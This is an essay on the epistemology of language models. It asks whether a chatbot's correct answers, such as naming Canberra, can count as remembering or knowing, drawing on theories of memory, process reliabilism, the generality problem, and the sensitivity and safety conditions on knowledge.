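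Michaelian does not think remembering requires a trace of the event. There is good evidence that people recall the past and imagine the future with the same mental system. An event that hasn't happened yet can't have left a trace, so the system must be able to construct a scene without one. On Michaelian's simulation theory, remembering an event is imagining it by a reliable process, one that tends to produce accurate results. On this view, the patient was confabulating because his injury had made the process unreliable, and he would have been confabulating even if he had won the race.

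Both theories thus allow that a person who confabulates can be right by luck. This weakens Hicks and colleagues' complaint that the word "confabulation" suggests a model fills gaps only when it gets things wrong. And if Michaelian is correct, healthy people also partly make things up when they remember correctly.

According to the philosopher Sarah Robins, the reconstructive view of memory is that successes and errors are both "outputs of a single, adaptive process". Hicks and colleagues describe ChatGPT in much the same way. Robins objects that the reconstructive view leaves no room for the difference between misremembering a real event and confabulating an event. Michaelian replies that a single process can work well or badly, and that most of what it produces is accurate when it works well. Neither Robins nor Michaelian concludes that people never remember anything.

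Bernecker prefers the causal theory, but he adds that a memory must depend on what the person originally took to be the case. In his example, Jane is so depressed that her memory turns every friendly encounter into an unfriendly one. She meets Jennifer, who openly dislikes her, and later recalls correctly that Jennifer disliked her. The meeting helped to cause this recollection, but Jane would have had the same one if Jennifer had seemed to like her, just as the stuck thermometer would read 0°C at any temperature. Bernecker therefore denies that Jane remembers Jennifer's dislike.

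### What the weights hold

Martin and Deutscher were mainly interested in memories of events, and their causal theory says that nobody remembers an event without having experienced it. A language model did not experience the founding of Canberra, so it can't remember it in that sense. But Bernecker applies the causal theory to facts as well, and a model is a better candidate for remembering those. Texts that named Canberra as Australia's capital changed the model's weights during training, and those changes persisted and now help produce the answer "Canberra". If the training text had never mentioned Australia, the model would presumably answer differently.

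This looks like a causal route that runs through a trace. Bernecker also requires that the person represented the fact in the past, so a critic could reply that a model in training only adjusts its weights and represents nothing. If the critic is wrong, the causal theory distinguishes the model's answer about the capital from its answer about the birthday, even though the model follows the same steps to produce both. A birthday that appears nowhere in the training text can't have left a trace, so a correct guess at it would be like Roger's lucky story.

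The weights don't contain the kind of trace that Martin and Deutscher had in mind, though. They thought of each trace as a distinct state with its own content, like a groove in a record. Each training text slightly shifts many weights, and each weight reflects many texts. Yet human memory may work like this too. Michaelian and Robins discuss John Sutton's view that memories are "blended, not laid down independently once and for all" in a network of connections. They regard this as a problem for the causal theory itself, because a connection shaped by many experiences doesn't link a memory to any one of them. Langland-Hassan takes up the same problem in *Propping up the Causal Theory*. Whether or not the theory can be defended against it, we can't use blended storage to show that people have memories and models don't.

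On the simulation theory, whether a model remembers would depend on whether it tends to get such things right and whether the answer comes from the model itself, not on whether its weights hold a trace. Michaelian adds the second requirement to exclude relearning, as when someone who has forgotten an event repeats what an old diary says about it. A chatbot that copies its answer from a web page would be doing the same. If a model could reliably work out a fact that no text had stated, someone who extended Michaelian's theory from events to facts could count this as a kind of remembering, while a causal theorist would call it inference.

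Bernecker objects that if memory retained nothing from past events, its accuracy would be a remarkable, unexplained correlation. A model's accuracy can be explained, at least for well-known facts, because its weights come from training on texts by people who had found out those facts.

Even if the weights hold something like memories, it doesn't follow that the model knows what it remembers. Bernecker imagines Jill, who learned that John F. Kennedy was assassinated in 1963. Her friends tell her it happened in 1964 and show her plausible but misleading evidence. Bernecker thinks she still remembers the correct year but no longer knows it, because she can't rule out what her friends told her.

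### Words for a chatbot's mistakes

Some of the terms for a chatbot's false statements also come from comparisons with human memory and perception. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject all three popular terms. Like Hicks and colleagues, they reject "hallucination" because they see no evidence that chatbots perceive anything. They add that hallucination belongs to perception, whereas a chatbot's output is more like speech, which cognitive scientists usually treat as a kind of action.

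They also object to "confabulation". In the sense that seems closest to what chatbots do, they argue, it means a failure to remember one's own past, and chatbots have no past of that kind. They deny that ChatGPT has an agenda, so they object to "bullshit" too, because Hicks and colleagues define even the soft variety in terms of the speaker's agenda. They suggest calling the statements "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong".

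Pantsar and Fabry also object that the words "hallucination" and "confabulation" can't make anything clearer, because researchers disagree about what they mean. This objection is weaker, since philosophers disagree at least as much about knowledge, and that is no reason to stop using the word "know". But the differences they describe are real, and stating a wrong birthday is not much like seeing a dagger that isn't there. The parity reply doesn't depend on the two being alike, because it uses human errors only to show that a process can produce both errors and knowledge. That can be true whatever the errors feel like, and even if they don't feel like anything.

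### How people explain themselves

People often can't tell how they arrived at a belief, though a critic of the parity reply might say that people, unlike models, can. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, borrow an example from the psychologist George Miller. If you ask people for their mother's maiden name, the answer comes to them at once. If you then ask how they came up with it, they usually say something like "It just came to me." They know the name even though they can't say how they recalled it. They may still be able to give reasons for trusting their answer, such as having seen the name on a birth certificate.

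Nisbett and Wilson were more interested in choices and judgments, which people explain without hesitation. In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. The blog post *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* reports that they preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by four to one, and that nobody gave its position as the reason. The shoppers mentioned the knit or sheerness instead, as Bernecker notes, and denied that the position had influenced them.

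According to Nisbett and Wilson, people who explain a choice don't observe what caused it. They consider what would plausibly cause such a choice, and they get it right if the real cause happens to be a plausible one. Nisbett and Wilson call these correct reports "incidentally correct" uses of a theory about causes. Hicks and colleagues similarly remark that ChatGPT tracks the truth only incidentally.

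But an incidentally correct explanation need not be lucky. A man who says that he jumped because of a loud bang may be relying on the general belief that bangs make people jump, which is a good guide to cases like his. The shoppers relied on the belief that people choose stockings for their quality, which was no guide when every pair was the same. So the same way of explaining one's behavior might produce knowledge in the first case and a mistake in the second.

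Philosophers still disagree about how much the stocking study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper could know which pair she liked best without knowing what made her like it.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. The statements were on a clipboard, and some were printed on a slip of paper that came off when the participant turned the page, revealing the same statements with their meaning reversed. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to.

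The experimenters then asked each participant to read out and explain three of the ratings, two of which now applied to reversed statements. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Many argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. The experimenters counted a reversal as noticed even if the participant mentioned a suspicion only afterwards. Participants noticed reversals more often when their opinions were strong, but they still missed 31% when they had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale.

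Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have found this "choice blindness" in a variety of domains. A person who defends a view she never expressed can't be describing the process that led to her original rating. However, some participants may have held their opinions loosely, and an opinion about surveillance is not a memory of a fact. The experiment shows that people can explain themselves fluently without knowing how they reached an opinion, but it doesn't show that they never know.

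### How far the comparison holds

The parity reply compares people and models in only one respect, so a critic can accept it and still point to other differences that might matter for knowledge. One is how often each is wrong, but this is a difference of degree. Human accuracy varies a great deal from task to task, as the word lists show, and a model's varies between capitals and birthdays. Models are worse than people at some tasks and better at others, and a current model can probably name more capital cities than most of its users.

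People can also often tell where their memories came from, such as whether they saw an accident or only heard about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this capacity, called source monitoring, as a central topic in current memory research, but it can fail. In "lost in the mall" experiments, people imagine an event that never happened to them and later take it for a memory. Michaelian attributes this mistake to faulty monitoring rather than to any fault in how they imagined the event.

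People and models differ in kind in their memory of events, because a model has no personal past to which it could trace a memory. They differ less in their memory of facts. Few people could say when they learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and nobody concludes from this that they don't know it. So a model's inability to name the text it learned a fact from doesn't by itself show that it doesn't know the fact. A model that couldn't distinguish at all between recalling a fact and making one up would have a more serious failing, but only experiments can show whether models can make this distinction.

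People correct many of their mistakes by looking again or by acting on them. A woman who waves at a stranger she has taken for a friend realises her mistake when he comes closer, and if she goes to the wrong row of a car park, she finds that her car isn't there. A model that answers from its weights alone can't check its answers against the world, so it differs from her in kind. The difference becomes more one of degree once a chatbot can search the web or run a program, because the results may contradict its first answer.

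It is less clear how much this matters to knowledge. The woman knew where her car was before she reached it, and people know many things they will never check. Correction matters mainly because it makes people's later judgments more accurate. A child who keeps reaching for things learns to judge how far away they are. Training also makes a model more accurate, but mostly by correcting it against text, which can be wrong.

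None of these differences supports the shared-process argument, since each would be a separate reason to deny that models know things. But the parity reply doesn't show that models do know things. A stopped clock is also right and wrong by a single process, and nobody gains knowledge by looking at it. The reply works for people because we are already sure that they know a great deal, and we don't need a theory of memory to be sure that the woman knew where she had parked.

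We can't assume the same about a language model, because whether it knows anything is in dispute. To argue that it does, we would need evidence that its answer about Canberra depends on the facts, like the woman's memory of her parking space and unlike Jane's memory of Jennifer. On most views of knowledge, we would also need to show that the model believes what it says.

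## Reliability, and which process to count

The woman who remembers where she parked will sometimes be wrong, but her memory is right far more often than a stopped clock. Process reliabilists think this reliability justifies her belief. Their theory would explain the parity reply's claim that one process can yield both errors and knowledge. But to apply the theory, we have to say which process we mean, and philosophers have argued for decades about how to do that.

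### Justification without infallibility

Frank Ramsey proposed in his short 1929 note *Knowledge* that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and obtained by a reliable process. *Ramsey's Reliabilism* (Tang 2025) reports that commentators see the note as anticipating later reliabilist theories. The most influential of these was Goldman's, in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* reports that a number of epistemologists came to regard Goldman's paper as a turning point.

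Goldman noticed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, which give us unjustified beliefs, often lead to error. The processes that usually give us justified beliefs, such as perception, memory and good reasoning, mostly lead to truth. So he proposed that a belief's justification depends on how reliable the process behind it is. Justification comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it on a distant hillside, because distant glimpses mislead us more often.

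Goldman gives no exact figure for how reliable a process must be, since our ordinary idea of justification is vague. But the figure is not 100%. "Belief-forming processes that sometimes produce error still confer justification," Goldman writes. If this is right, the fact that a model's correct answers share a process with its errors doesn't rule out knowledge. What matters is how common the errors are. (A reliable process isn't enough for knowledge either, because a justified belief can still be true by luck, as in Gettier cases.)

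Memory needs a slightly different standard, because it can't turn a false belief into a true one. If a girl read in a misprinted book that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey, and she still believes it years later, her memory is working properly. Goldman therefore asks how often memory yields true beliefs when the beliefs that went into it were true. By this standard, a model that repeats an out-of-date capital from its training text has stored the information well, and a model that invents a birthday has not.

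Goldman also requires the beliefs that go into memory to be justified. It is unclear how to apply this to a model, which had no earlier beliefs about Canberra and learned from texts by people who did. The theory is about beliefs, and whether a model has any is a separate question. But we can ask how reliable a model's answers are without settling that question, as we can with a thermometer.

### One answer, many processes

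Suppose a model correctly answers 57 of 60 questions about capital cities and 6 of 40 about the birthdays of obscure people. One of its correct answers is "Canberra". The reliability of the process that produced this answer depends on how we describe the process.

| Description of the process | Correct answers | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | 63 of 100 | 63% |
| Answering a question about a capital city | 57 of 60 | 95% |
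| Answering a question about an obscure birthday | 6 of 40 | 15% |
| Giving an answer that is right | 63 of 63 | 100% |

All of these descriptions except the one about birthdays fit "Canberra". A reliabilist who describes the process as answering questions about capitals will probably call the answer justified. One who describes it as predicting text probably won't, since 63% is not very reliable. If we describe it as giving a correct answer, every correct answer comes from a perfectly reliable process, and calling the process reliable means only that the answer is true.

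This is the generality problem. Goldman noticed it in 1979, and Conee and Feldman argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) that it is fatal to the theory. In their example, Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and comes to believe that there is a maple nearby. She plainly knows this. But the process behind her belief is a case of seeing, of identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and of identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window. Seeing is fairly reliable, identifying maples by their leaves is more reliable, and identifying trees behind solid obstructions is usually very unreliable.

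Only a type of process, which can occur many times, can be right 95% of the time. The particular events in Smith's eyes and brain happened once and produced one true belief, so reliabilists can't avoid choosing a type by pointing to those events. The same goes for the single computation that produced "Canberra".

Even the figure of 63% depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. We would expect the same model to get 87% right if 90 questions were about capitals and 10 about birthdays, and 23% if 10 were about capitals and 90 about birthdays. Conee and Feldman adopt William Alston's suggestion that a process is reliable if it would yield a high proportion of truths in a wide range of situations like those we typically encounter. People presumably ask chatbots about capitals more often than about the birthdays of obscure people, so this might raise the figure for predicting text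 well above 63%. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters* (2019), treats choosing the situations and choosing the process as separate problems, but a reliabilist has to solve both.

Hicks and colleagues write that "the very same process" produces a model's true and false outputs. They are right if the process is predicting text, but they may be wrong if we classify processes more finely. We can't conclude anything from their claim about how reliable the process is until we have chosen a type of process.

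Anyone who makes the shared-process argument, reliabilist or not, needs a way to count processes, because one of the argument's premises is that the model has only one. This is true whether or not the generality problem arises for every theory of justification. The philosopher Michael Bishop has argued that every such theory needs a solution to the problem. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replied by describing a form of it that is specific to process reliabilism.

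### What would count as a solution

One of Conee and Feldman's three conditions for a solution is that it must be principled, so we can't pick a type case by case to get the verdict we want. Otherwise someone who already thinks the model knows its capitals will choose the 95% type, and someone who thinks it knows nothing will choose the 63% type. Conee and Feldman compare choosing types this way to saying that horses win races because they are of "the suitable type", and then deciding what is suitable by seeing which horses won.

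The solution must also give believable verdicts, and it must explain justification by reliability without bringing in some other standard. If the only two types were "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", the verdicts might well be right, but they would be explained by the adequacy of the evidence instead of by reliability.

They argue that no familiar way of classifying processes meets these conditions. Common sense gives us too many types, and most are too broad. A quick glance at a garden can justify the belief that there is a tree in it, but not a belief about how many leaves the tree has. Science also puts a single process under several types. A pot of water boiling at sea level is a case of water boiling at that pressure, of water boiling, and of a liquid boiling, and all three types are physically real. Similarly, a model's answer could be at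 once a long series of multiplications, a prediction of the next token and the retrieval of a stored fact.

If we choose the narrowest type that includes every cause of the belief, some guesses count as perfectly reliable. Conee and Feldman imagine Jones, who counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because he thinks nine is the magic number for elms. Only elm leaves have that many notches, so anyone who formed this belief in exactly this way would be right. A model that outputs "1 January" for every birthday it hasn't stored will produce similar cases. If someone was born on that day, outputting "1 January" in response to their name always gives the right answer, but it is still a guess.

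We also can't let the process the speaker has in mind determine which one to count. Suppose Jones watches Smith glimpse a bird in poor light and says that Smith can't know its species, but Smith recognised it by its song. Whether Smith knows depends on how she formed her belief, and Jones is mistaken about that. A user who assumes that a chatbot looked up an answer may be making the same kind of mistake.

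Conee and Feldman conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak". Reliabilists have proposed several solutions since, but whether any of them succeeds is still an open question, according to PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers. Three of these proposals would classify a language model's answers quite differently.

### Dividing wherever accuracy differs

In 2004, James Beebe proposed a rule based on statistics. As Lyons describes it, two beliefs come from the same type of process only if the same algorithm produced them and they are alike in every factor that affects the chance of a true result. A factor *F* divides a type *T* if

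*P*(true | *T* and *F*) ≠ *P*(true | *T*)

In the example, the probability of a correct answer is 63% overall but 95% for questions about capitals. Because the subject affects this probability, Beebe's rule puts capitals and birthdays into separate types. The day of the week presumably doesn't affect it, so the rule doesn't divide types by day.

This seems a sensible result, and reaching it didn't require intuitions about the model. But the dividing never has to stop. The model was right about 57 countries and wrong about three. If we list the 57, then whether a question is about a listed country also affects accuracy, which is 95% overall but 100% for the listed countries and zero for the other three. We end up with one type that is always right and another that is always wrong.

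Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson showed that this is a general problem with Beebe's rule, which implies that a belief is justified if and only if it is true. That can't be correct, since a reliable process is supposed to be able to produce a justified false belief. We could save the rule by allowing only some factors to divide a type, such as how often a fact appeared in the training text. But then we would need a reason to allow those factors and not the list of 57 countries.

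### Algorithms and parameters

Lyons holds that we should classify processes by how they work, that is, by their algorithms, and not by how often they are right. An algorithm here is a step-by-step procedure for getting from an input to an output. To multiply 7 by 8, we can look up the answer in a table, or start from zero and add 7 eight times. Both give the same answer, but they are different algorithms and so different processes. Lyons leaves it to psychologists to discover which algorithms people use.

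The algorithm alone is too broad a type, because someone may run the same one sober or drunk, in daylight or at dusk. So Lyons adds parameters, which are general variables that affect how an algorithm runs according to some psychological law, such as attention, mood, the contrast of an image and the strength of a feeling of knowing. The relevant type is the algorithm together with the values of all its parameters. For Smith's belief about the maple, that type is visual recognition of natural objects with an image of a certain size, contrast and so on. The window is not a parameter unless the glass distorts what she sees.

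A single process can handle different subject matter. Recognising a dog and recognising a cat are the same process if they depend on a single mechanism. Lyons's test is whether damage could remove one ability and leave the other. If anything that stopped a person from recognising dogs would also stop her from recognising cats, she has one algorithm for both.

Suppose a birdwatcher uses one algorithm for all birds but, without realising it, is much more accurate about some species than others. Lyons accepts the surprising consequence that, at least in some such cases, all the birdwatcher's beliefs about birds are equally justified. To make this more plausible, Lyons imagines someone who "multiplies" numbers by adding them. This person gets 2 × 2 right, but the belief that 2 × 2 is 4 is no better justified than the belief that 3 × 5 is 8.

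This example makes the shared-process argument look strongest. If a model runs one algorithm with the same parameter values for capitals and for birthdays, the relevant process type is the one that is 63% reliable. "Canberra" would then be like the answer to 2 × 2, a correct result from a poor method. We couldn't defend it by citing the model's success on capitals, just as we couldn't defend the bad multiplier by citing his success on 2 × 2.

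Goldman's suggestion that the relevant processes should accept inputs with any content supports Lyons on this point. Otherwise, if the Pope were infallible, believing whatever he asserts would count as a perfectly reliable process, yet Goldman thinks the resulting beliefs would be unjustified. "Answering questions about capital cities" accepts only one kind of content, so it would not be a relevant process either.

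But a model's answers might differ in more than their subject. The model might retrieve a stored fact for some questions and produce something typical, such as a common date, for others. These would be different algorithms if researchers could disable the retrieval and leave the guessing intact. Even if the model uses a single algorithm, how firmly training has fixed a fact in the weights could be a parameter. Kalai and colleagues' result about birthdays that appear only once in the training text suggests that laws connect a model's errors with its training, though Lyons has in mind the laws of human psychology.

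The six correct birthdays show why this way of dividing the answers may be better than dividing them by subject. If the model had picked all 40 dates at random, the chance of getting six or more right would be less than one in 500 million. So the model had almost certainly stored something about most of those six people. Classifying its answers by subject groups these six with 34 possibly unrelated failures and counts them all as products of a process that is 15% reliable.

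Suppose instead that the model had stored answers to 61 of the 100 questions, 55 about capitals and 6 about birthdays, and that one stored capital was out of date. It guessed the rest, and got three more capitals right by naming the largest city. It still got 57 capitals and 6 birthdays right in total. But retrieval was right 60 times out of 61, or 98%, and guessing was right 3 times out of 39, or 8%. The three lucky capitals now belong with the guesses, and the six birthdays with the retrieved facts. Because retrieval produced an error and guessing produced some right answers, this division isn't trivial in the way that defining the process as "giving an answer that is right" would be.

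These numbers are invented, and we would need experiments on what happens in a real model's layers to find out whether its answers divide like this. Needing those experiments is a drawback of Lyons's theory if we want a verdict now. It is also a strength, because under the theory we can't choose a type to suit our opinion of chatbots, and we know what we would need to find out.

### Everyday categories

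Erik Olsson's proposal relies on the categories people ordinarily use. According to Lyons, Olsson is trying to explain what leads us to call a belief justified, which may differ from what makes it justified. We begin with the narrowest category the process belongs to and note whether that category is reliable. The relevant type is the broadest category that gets the same verdict.

Suppose "reliable" means right at least 80% of the time, and people have only the categories "answering questions", "answering questions about capitals" and "answering questions about birthdays". The narrowest category for "Canberra" is answering questions about capitals, which is reliable. Answering questions in general is not, at 63%, so the relevant type is answering questions about capitals. For a birthday, the narrowest category is right 15% of the time and answering questions in general is right 63% of the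 time. Both are unreliable, so the relevant type is the broader one, and the verdict is the same as it would be for the narrower one.

As this example shows, the verdict is always the one we would reach using the narrowest category alone, so it depends on how narrow a category can be. Lyons objects that Olsson sets no lower limit. If "answering this question on this occasion" is a category, its reliability is either 100% or 0%, and an answer is again justified if and only if it is true.

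Olsson could reply that nobody ordinarily thinks in such narrow categories. The philosopher Martin Jönsson has studied how people classify these processes, and Lyons takes the results to show that people mostly use broad types such as seeing, hearing, remembering and having a hunch. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, also expects common-sense categories to be fairly broad.

It is hard to say what these categories are for a language model. Many users may have just one, "asking a chatbot", in which case "Canberra" comes from a process that is 63% reliable. Others may have learned to distinguish between a chatbot that looks something up, one that answers from memory and one that makes something up. They would judge "Canberra" more favourably, although the model and its answer are the same. Olsson's rule may therefore help to explain why people disagree about whether chatbots know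 things, but it is less suited to deciding who is right. And if we classify answers as remembered or made up, we still have to find out which are which.

### Same description, different scores

None of the three rules makes "predicting the next token" the relevant type just because it accurately describes what the model does. There is also direct evidence that this description doesn't determine how reliable a model is. Humanity's Last Exam tests models on difficult questions from many academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set, and later models have scored several times higher.

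Some of the later models could use tools such as web search, which may account for part of the difference. But they too produced their answers one token at a time, including the text that operated the tools. So "predicting tokens" describes both a model that got nearly every question wrong and others that were right several times as often. Someone who argued in early 2025 that language models were too unreliable to know such things would have been relying on the 8%, not on the fact that they predict tokens. A score on this test is also an average over many subjects, so it doesn't show how well a model does on any one of them.

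In *Chinese Chat Room*, Šekrst (2024) applies reliabilism to language models and argues that we can hold them to the same standard as people, which is to be fairly reliable. Šekrst cites a measure on which GPT-4 Turbo was factually consistent 97.5% of the time, while other models hallucinated in 10–20% of cases. Šekrst concludes that generating text can be a reliable process, but only with methods to reduce hallucination, such as retrieving documents and adding them to the prompt.

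These figures are now more than two years old, and they illustrate the generality problem. The 97.5% measures how faithfully a model summarises a document it has been given, which is a different task from recalling a birthday. Šekrst acknowledges that the figure is only a sample metric. A model that retrieves documents arguably uses a different process from one that answers from its weights alone, so success with retrieval doesn't show that the weights are a reliable source.

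Šekrst doesn't try to solve the generality problem but suggests adapting Lyons's approach, with the temperature setting as one of a model's parameters. For example, lowering the temperature of the imaginary model from earlier made "Canberra" more probable, so the same weights became more reliable on the same question. But its chance of naming the right birthday for someone born on 14 May stayed below 0.3%, because a lower temperature can help a model retrieve a fact but can't supply a missing one.

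Šekrst describes the parallels between human and artificial knowledge as real but declines to attribute beliefs to models. Šekrst argues that the reliabilist's questions make sense when asked about a model, a claim that remains plausible even if the figures used to support it don't hold up.

### What a user can tell

In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), Magnus doubts that we can usefully measure a chatbot's reliability. Magnus thinks reporting a percentage of true and false outputs makes no sense, because the figure depends on which chatbot we ask, when we ask it, what the topic is and how we word the question. Developers may also change the model between conversations.

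This is a good objection to a single figure such as 63%, but it doesn't rule out narrower ones. "This version answers 95% of questions about capitals correctly" makes sense, though it may go out of date. Magnus shows that someone looking at an answer often can't tell which figure applies to it.

One way to judge an unfamiliar source is to test it on things we already know and, if it does well, trust it on things we don't. Magnus tried this on ChatGPT with the argument from inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science, and then with the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that only a handful of papers use for a related idea. ChatGPT could answer well about inductive risk and then get the thesis badly wrong. In one conversation it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although Popper and Lewis are not in the name.

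Testing a human expert on things we already know works because it would be a coincidence if the expert's knowledge ran out exactly where ours does. A chatbot's knowledge may well run out there, since chatbots and people both tend to do well on widely discussed topics and poorly on others. Someone who checks our imaginary model on twenty capitals would therefore be wrong to rely on that check when asking it for an obscure birthday. Style doesn't help either. People who can write like physicists have usually learned some physics, but a model can reproduce the style without getting the physics right.

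Magnus's examples come from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and a current model might pass these tests. The difficulty would remain for any model whose accuracy varies widely between questions while its tone stays the same, but it is a difficulty for the user. If the model retrieved "Canberra" by a process that is 98% reliable, the user's inability to tell that answer from a guess doesn't make the process less reliable. For a reliabilist, whether the user is justified in believing the answer is a separate question from whether the model could know it.

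### Reliability without reasons

Even if we settle on a type of process and find that it is highly reliable, some philosophers would still deny that the model knows anything, because it has no grasp of why its answers are right. Beddor discusses two well-known examples that support their view. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he is clairvoyant or that clairvoyance is possible. One morning Norman has a hunch that the president is in New York, and he believes it. Keith Lehrer imagined Truetemp, whose surgeon has secretly put a device in his head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp believes, without any idea why, that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside.

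Both beliefs come from reliable processes, yet many philosophers think neither is justified. A language model might seem to be in Truetemp's position. Its developers gave it weights that produce accurate answers about capitals, and it can't inspect those weights to see where the answers come from.

Lyons, a reliabilist, thinks that Truetemp's belief is unjustified because of where his ability came from. He holds that a belief we don't infer from other beliefs must, to be justified, come from a system that developed through some combination of learning and innate constraints. But a surgeon installed Lehrer's device, the Tempucomp. A model's ability to name capitals developed through learning, within limits set by the design of its network. On Lyons's view, this makes the model less like Truetemp than it first appears, though he was writing about minds, not models.

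Goldman replies that Norman has evidence against his own belief. If he were clairvoyant, he would surely have noticed by now that his hunches kept being right. Beddor finds this plausible and tests it with Baby Norman, who lies in his crib and believes by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has had no chance to check his hunches, and Beddor is inclined to say that his belief is justified. If so, the adult Norman's mistake was to ignore what he had reason to think about himself, and knowledge doesn't always require a grasp of reasons.

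Goldman argued in 1979 that justified belief can't always require the believer to have an account of what justifies it. Animals and young children have justified beliefs without any view of how they formed them, and an adult can justifiably believe something after forgetting the evidence for it. A critic who requires a model to know why its answers are reliable must either deny that young children have knowledge or explain why the standard for models is higher. Perhaps the reason is that we treat a chatbot's answer as expert testimony, and we expect experts to have reasons. But that is a standard for giving advice, and a child can know where her father is without meeting it.

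A weaker requirement survives, which is that a believer must not ignore evidence he already has. Goldman imagines Jones, whose parents tell him, falsely but convincingly, that his memories of being seven are not genuine. Jones keeps believing the memories, which are accurate, but Goldman denies that he is now justified, because he could and should have used the evidence his parents gave him. Goldman doesn't think that we must always look for new evidence, so a model needn't search the web before every answer. But if something in its own network already indicates that it has no record of a person's birthday, and it names a date anyway, its answer would fail Goldman's condition even if the date were right.

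## Correct by luck or by competence

Even a reliable process can arrive at a truth by luck. Hunter Kallay and Kristina Gehrman, philosophers at the University of Tennessee, think this happens whenever a language model is right. In an essay for VentureBeat, they call a model's true outputs Gettier cases, in which a justified belief is true only by luck. They borrow an example from Dharmottara, an 8th-century Indian Buddhist philosopher. Travellers looking for water see a mirage, walk to it, and find real water there under a rock. They were right that there was water there, but they didn't know it.

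In this comparison, the model's answer is the mirage. Evidence for the answer probably exists somewhere in the training text, like the water under the rock, but Kallay and Gehrman say it played no part in producing the answer. They say that if we ask the model to justify itself, we get only a "Gettier justification", text that looks like a justification.

The comparison with a mirage fits some answers better than others. The mirage would have looked the same over dry sand. A lucky guess at a birthday is similarly independent of the actual date, but the answer "Canberra" depends on the training text. Kallay and Gehrman also accept that a model trained on good data will quite likely be right, whereas seeing a mirage doesn't make it likely that there is water.

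It is also unclear whose belief is lucky. A Gettier case requires a justified belief, yet Kallay and Gehrman say that models have no reasoning that could justify one. The term "Gettier case" therefore fits the user better than the model. If a user has good reason to trust a chatbot and believes its lucky guess about someone's birthday, the user has a justified true belief but doesn't know the birthday. Whether this is true of every user depends on whether every correct answer is as lucky as that one.

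### Sensitivity and safety

Several philosophers quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* agree that a lucky guess isn't knowledge. But some kinds of luck don't prevent knowledge. A man who happens to look out of the window as a tree falls is lucky to have seen it, and he still knows that it fell. Likewise, a model may be lucky that its training text included someone's birthday, but that doesn't make its correct answer a lucky guess. To exclude only the luck that prevents knowledge, philosophers ask what would have happened if things had been different.

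Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that people know something only if they would not have believed it, by the same method, had it been false. A belief that meets this condition is called sensitive. Becker and Black describe the basic idea as a capacity to tell the situation in which the belief is true from others. Nozick added a matching condition, which Oxford Bibliographies (2020) gives as "if p were true, S would believe that p".

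The answer "Canberra" seems to meet Nozick's condition. If Australia had chosen a different capital, most pages would name that city, and so would the model. But if the government had moved to Sydney last week, a model trained last year would still answer "Canberra". Nozick's condition concerns the closest situation to the actual one in which the belief is false, so whether the model meets it depends on which of these two situations counts as closer. The same difficulty arises for people. A woman whose car is where she parked it would still believe it was there if a thief had just driven it away, yet we normally say that she knows where it is.

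Partly because of problems like this, many philosophers prefer a different condition, safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives Ernest Sosa's version, that if the person were to believe *p*, *p* would be true. If B(*p*) means that the person believes *p*, and □→ means "if this were so, that would be so", the two conditions are:

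Sensitivity: ¬*p* □→ ¬B(*p*)

Safety: B(*p*) □→ *p*

These conditions aren't equivalent, although they look like the same condition turned round. In David Lewis's example, Boris avoided a party because Olga was going. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. It doesn't follow that Boris would have stayed at home if Olga had, since he would have been glad to go without her.

In Duncan Pritchard's version of safety, a belief must be true in most of the nearby possible worlds where the person forms it in the same way, and in all of the very closest ones. Nearby worlds are ways things could have gone without much being different. Sosa and Timothy Williamson allow no errors in any nearby world. If thefts are rare where the woman parked, a world in which someone stole her car is not nearby, so her belief is safe.

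### Asking the same question twenty times

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia 20 times in varied wording, and it is right every time. We then ask it 20 times for the birthday of an obscure person, and it is right once. The model samples its tokens the same way in both cases, but only its answer about the capital looks safe. Its one correct answer about the birthday could easily have been wrong, because the other 19 were.

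With a person, we can only imagine how a moment of recall might have gone differently. With a model, we can run the same weights again with a new random draw, which comes close to visiting a nearby world. (Researchers also resample answers to measure a model's uncertainty.)

Twenty correct answers in a row can't show that a model meets Sosa's or Williamson's stricter condition, though, because a model that was wrong 14% of the time would still get 20 in a row right about 5% of the time. One correct birthday in 20 runs also doesn't show that the model stored anything. A model that picked dates at random would be right at least once in 20 tries for about 5% of people.

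An answer can also be perfectly stable and still be lucky. Suppose a model gives "1 January" as its stock answer to birthday questions, and the person it is asked about happens to have been born on that day. We can't detect the guess by repeating the question, but we can by asking about other people. The sensitivity condition correctly rules out knowledge here, because the model would have output "1 January" even if the person had been born on the 2nd.

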